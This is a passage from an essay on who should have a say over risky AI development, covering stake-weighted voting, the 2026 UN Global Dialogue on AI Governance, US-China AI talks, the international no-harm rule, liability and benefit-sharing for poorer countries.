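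The last row follows from Brighouse and Fleurbaey's point that stakes must be measured separately for each pair of options. If the risk falls by 22% a year, as in the earlier timing example, five years of work would cut the risk from 10% to 2.9%. After allowing for deaths during the wait, people in A would gain an average of 2.7 years by waiting, those in B 2.3 and those in C 2.1. These stakes are close enough that equal votes would be about right, and all three countries would vote to wait. Whoever chooses the options on the ballot may therefore have more power than the voters.

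For a shared catastrophe, counting each person's life equally seems the best rule, because it doesn't require estimates of whose life is longer or happier, which nobody could agree on. For a regional harm, the proportional rule is better. If a tool threatens hospitals only in region C, people there should have most of the say about its release.

Niko Kolodny holds that a procedure that gives anyone a say should give everyone an equal one, because unequal votes place some people above others. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* argues that weighting votes by how much each person has at stake need not do this. One reason to agree is that someone with more weight in one decision will have less in another. But a decision about superintelligence may happen only once, in which case the weights would never even out.

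On Brighouse and Fleurbaey's account, experts don't get extra votes. Engineers at an AI company may persuade others with good arguments, but knowing how a system works doesn't entitle them to decide how much danger a stranger should face.

### Who has a voice in late 2026

In 2024 a United Nations advisory body compared seven international AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD and the G20 and the declaration from Britain's 2023 safety summit. Seven rich countries were party to all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none.

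More governments now attend talks on AI governance. More than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). In an announcement carried in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), the UN conceded that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences "have had the least say" in the rules, and claimed that the Dialogue corrects this by giving every government an equal seat.

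An equal seat gives a country little influence if the body can't decide anything. The US and China can also ignore whatever the others say. The meeting's main product was an 18-page summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is supposed to move towards common understandings. The basic difficulty, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), is that including everyone gives the forum its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator.

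Before the Dialogue, the UN also set up a scientific panel with 40 members from every region. They serve in a personal capacity, and the UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. In its preliminary report, the panel warned that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel gives smaller governments advice that doesn't come from AI companies and that many of them couldn't afford to produce themselves, but it can't inspect a model without the developer's cooperation.

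India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the fourth in a series that had met in Britain, South Korea and France. The host influences the agenda, and the change of name from "safety" to "impact" reflected a greater interest in what AI could do for poorer countries. But the summits' declarations are not binding.

On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council. Its decisions can bind every member state, so it is formally the most powerful of these bodies. Ten of its 15 members are elected and can question the companies, propose measures and vote. The US and China each have a veto, so the other members can't restrain either country.

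The governments with the most influence over developers have been negotiating with each other. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

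Other countries are not part of that dialogue. They benefit if it reduces the danger of a catastrophe, but they may not get the warnings. The channel Bessent described runs between Washington and Beijing, and Australia would not have learned about the break-in at its Medicare portal any sooner because of it.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement is not in any written statement, so a third country could hardly hold either side to it. The same week, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation"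 of AI.

The White House accord of 29 September gives other countries even less. Trump and six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Good audits would protect people abroad too, but their governments have no right to see the results.

So nearly every country can take part only in forums that can't control the developers, because it is excluded from the talks that might. Some non-developer states have other sources of influence. The European Union can set conditions for selling AI to its 450 million people. The Netherlands is home to the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Most of these places are rich. The Carnegie Endowment points out that in 2024 six American technology companies each had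 a market value larger than the yearly output of any African country, and that governments in poorer countries may fear losing investment if they regulate such firms.

### The duty not to harm other countries

International law gives weak states another argument, because no country may knowingly let people use its territory to cause serious harm in another. The classic case concerns a privately owned smelter at Trail, in western Canada, whose sulphur fumes damaged crops and trees in the United States. In 1941 arbitrators held that Canada was responsible and had to control the fumes.

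This no-harm rule requires due diligence, meaning the care one could reasonably expect of a government given the danger and its means, so a government isn't liable for every accident. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify Argentina properly before authorising a pulp mill on a river the two countries share, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. In 2025 the same court advised that the duty to prevent harm also covers climate change, and that a government can break it by failing to regulate private companies.

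Suppose an AI agent from country A shuts down hospitals in country C. If A had no testing rules and ignored earlier incidents, C would have a strong claim. If A had required good tests, inspected the company and warned C promptly, C might have no claim even though its patients died. The rule protects people from careless governments, but not from all the risk that remains when a government is careful.

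Whether it extends to AI is also uncertain. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission proposed articles on hazardous activities, including those with a low probability of disastrous harm, which seems to include AI. But the articles apply only to harm through physical consequences, which may leave out much of the damage from software, and governments disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. The articles would make a government consult the countries it endangers, but would let it go ahead without their agreement as long as it took their interests into account.

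Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI because of the danger of extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which they argue is a general principle of international law. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing action against serious and irreversible harm. Combined with the human right to life, it would require governments to act before anyone can prove the danger is real.

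The argument is strongest on uncertainty, since it makes no sense to wait for proof of a risk if the proof would be extinction. Its legal basis is weaker. Lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires. China has never ratified the main treaty that protects the right to life, and the United States denies that the treaty applies to people outside US territory. Even if the argument succeeds, a duty to regulate doesn't settle whether a 1% risk is acceptable, and it might make people in B safer without giving them a say.

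A majority of the UN General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, and no country can veto the request. This gives other countries a way to bring AI before the court even though they generally can't sue the US or China there, because neither accepts its general jurisdiction. The court's climate opinion came from a campaign led by Vanuatu, which has about 300,000 people. Poorer countries could obtain an opinion on AI without the developers' permission. It would not be binding, but courts and negotiators could cite it.

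### Would a wider say work?

A worldwide vote is unrealistic. India's 2024 election, the largest ever held, had about 640 million voters and took six weeks. A world vote would involve several billion, many of them under governments that don't count votes honestly. Voting by states is easier but badly out of proportion, since in the UN General Assembly Tuvalu's 10,000 people have the same vote as India's 1.4 billion. These are good objections to a referendum, but they don't rule out consultation, warnings or a right to negotiate.

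People who favour speed also worry that rivals won't wait. Suppose a careful company's launch would carry a 10% risk, which a year of consultation and safety work would cut to 7.8%. During that year, a reckless rival might launch first, with a 20% risk. Waiting then lowers the overall risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 18%. The danger from rivals is a serious reason not to stop alone, and also a reason to bring the rival into an agreement. It doesn't justify ignoring B and C, because governments can consult them while the safety work is under way.

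Annalena Baerbock, the president of the UN General Assembly, said in Geneva that groups of countries could adopt safeguards without waiting for all 193 members (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). She was talking about children, but a group that included the US and China could do the same for catastrophic risks.

### Do governments speak for their people?

Giving C's people a larger say could leave them worse off if their ruler casts the vote. In the table, priority for the worse off gave C 51% of the say, enough to block a launch that would take the equivalent of 6.5 free years from each of its people. Their ruler might instead use that share to vote for the launch because he wants the surveillance tools.

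Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that when people can't represent themselves, whoever is most likely to take proper account of their interests should act as their trustee. They have in mind children and people with severe cognitive disabilities. Citizens of a dictatorship are able to speak for themselves, but their government prevents it, so for them a trustee is at best a temporary substitute.

A dictator represents his people better on some subjects than on others. He would die in a human extinction too, and he probably wants the hospitals and power stations to keep working. Other governments could reasonably listen to him about extinction and infrastructure failure but distrust him about policing and censorship. Exiles, independent doctors and journalists may be better guides to those two subjects, although they may not be typical of the people at home.

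EJIL: Talk! found that the statement at the Geneva meeting by the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Australia, Uruguay and the EU called for AI grounded in human rights law. Japan's statement didn't mention rights either, so leaving them out doesn't prove that a government is repressive. But people in C can't count on a bloc of governments to defend their liberties.

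Elected governments' priorities can also differ from the public's. In the written submissions to the UN before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to put building their own countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Campaigners are more likely than ordinary people to send a submission, so the submissions are weak evidence of what most people want.

### If the majority chooses speed

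Giving more people a say over AI might not favour caution, although people who want a slower pace often support it for that reason. In most surveys, people in poorer countries view AI more favourably than people in rich Western ones, so a world assembly might vote to go faster.

Anyone who appeals to the all-affected principle has to take that result seriously. Rejecting the vote because poor people chose wrongly would repeat the paternalism that critics saw in the campaign against GM crops. But a majority can be mistaken about its interests. People in B might vote for a launch because they expect the medicines, but never receive them. Guaranteeing access before the vote would make their choice better informed and more likely to benefit them. A vote for speed would not remove the need to make the launch as safe as possible, because the outvoted minority would still have its complaint.

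### What the remedies would deliver

| Remedy | Against a shared catastrophe | Against a regional harm | In country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats for governments | Some influence over rules and pace | Earlier warnings, if the rules require them | The ruler takes the seat |
| Citizens' assemblies | Informed public pressure | Little | Members may be afraid to speak |
| Liability | Little, since nobody could sue afterwards | Money for victims and a reason to take care | Victims need a foreign court |
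| Benefit-sharing | A better return for running the risk | Stronger clinics and services | The ruler may keep the benefits |
| Shared defensive tools | Little | Fewer successful attacks | Hospitals are safer, but the police may get the tools too |

Seats on a committee give poorer countries more say when they come with real voting power. The fund that helps poorer countries phase out ozone-destroying chemicals has a committee with seven members from richer countries and seven from poorer ones. If they can't agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority of each group. Rich countries accepted this partly because the ozone treaty would have failed without China and India. To get a similar vote on AI, poorer countries would need similar leverage. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that an international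 framework would let smaller countries pool their interests when they negotiate with great powers and companies. Together they could use their markets, minerals and data to bargain more effectively than any of them could alone.

Citizens' assemblies avoid some of the problems with governments by choosing ordinary people at random. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change selected 100 people from around the world by lottery. If an assembly of that size had seats in proportion to population, about 17 members would come from high-income countries, including only four from the United States. Members could hear from experts and would not need to win an election or please a donor. But nearly everyone would have only a chance of being selected, which gives them much less say than a vote, and governments could ignore the result.

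Liability gives companies a reason to prevent regional harms, but victims first need a way to bring a claim to the company. According to the Carnegie Endowment, people in poorer countries who seek redress often reach a regional office that handles sales and has little authority over anything else. Proving that a foreign laboratory was careless would be even harder. The law on space objects offers a better model, because a state that launches one must pay for damage on the ground even if it was careful. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million under those rules and other principles of law, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. A similar rule for AI would let C's hospitals claim compensation without proving fault, provided someone could trace the attack to a particular system.

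Benefit-sharing would do the most for people in B. In the launch example, raising their access from 25% to 75% would increase their average years from 36 to 45, while halving the launch risk would add only two years. Benefit-sharing would not be enough in C, where the same improvement in access would leave people with the equivalent of 22.5 free years, fewer than the 24.5 they have without AI, because the regime would have become harsher.

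Poorer countries have sometimes won such bargains. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Four years later the World Health Organization's members agreed on a system in which companies that use the samples reserve some vaccines and medicines for countries in need. For AI, the UN has proposed a fund to narrow the gap between countries, but in July 2026 Baerbock said it was too early to discuss figures. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) argues that such help is a duty of cooperation under the main treaty on economic and social rights, rather than charity. The United States has signed that treaty but never ratified it.

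Defensive tools could help soonest. In the earlier hospital example, if a scanning service found enough flaws to cut successful attacks from one in four to one in 20, the yearly chance of a shutdown would fall from 2.5% to 0.5%. A tool that finds flaws can also help attackers, so giving every government the model itself would be dangerous. A developer could instead scan the hospital's systems with the hospital's permission and send the results to the people who maintain them. It could also promise to report any incident involving its agents to the affected country within a day or two. These steps don't require a treaty or a new world body, but the developer would still decide how much risk everyone else faces.
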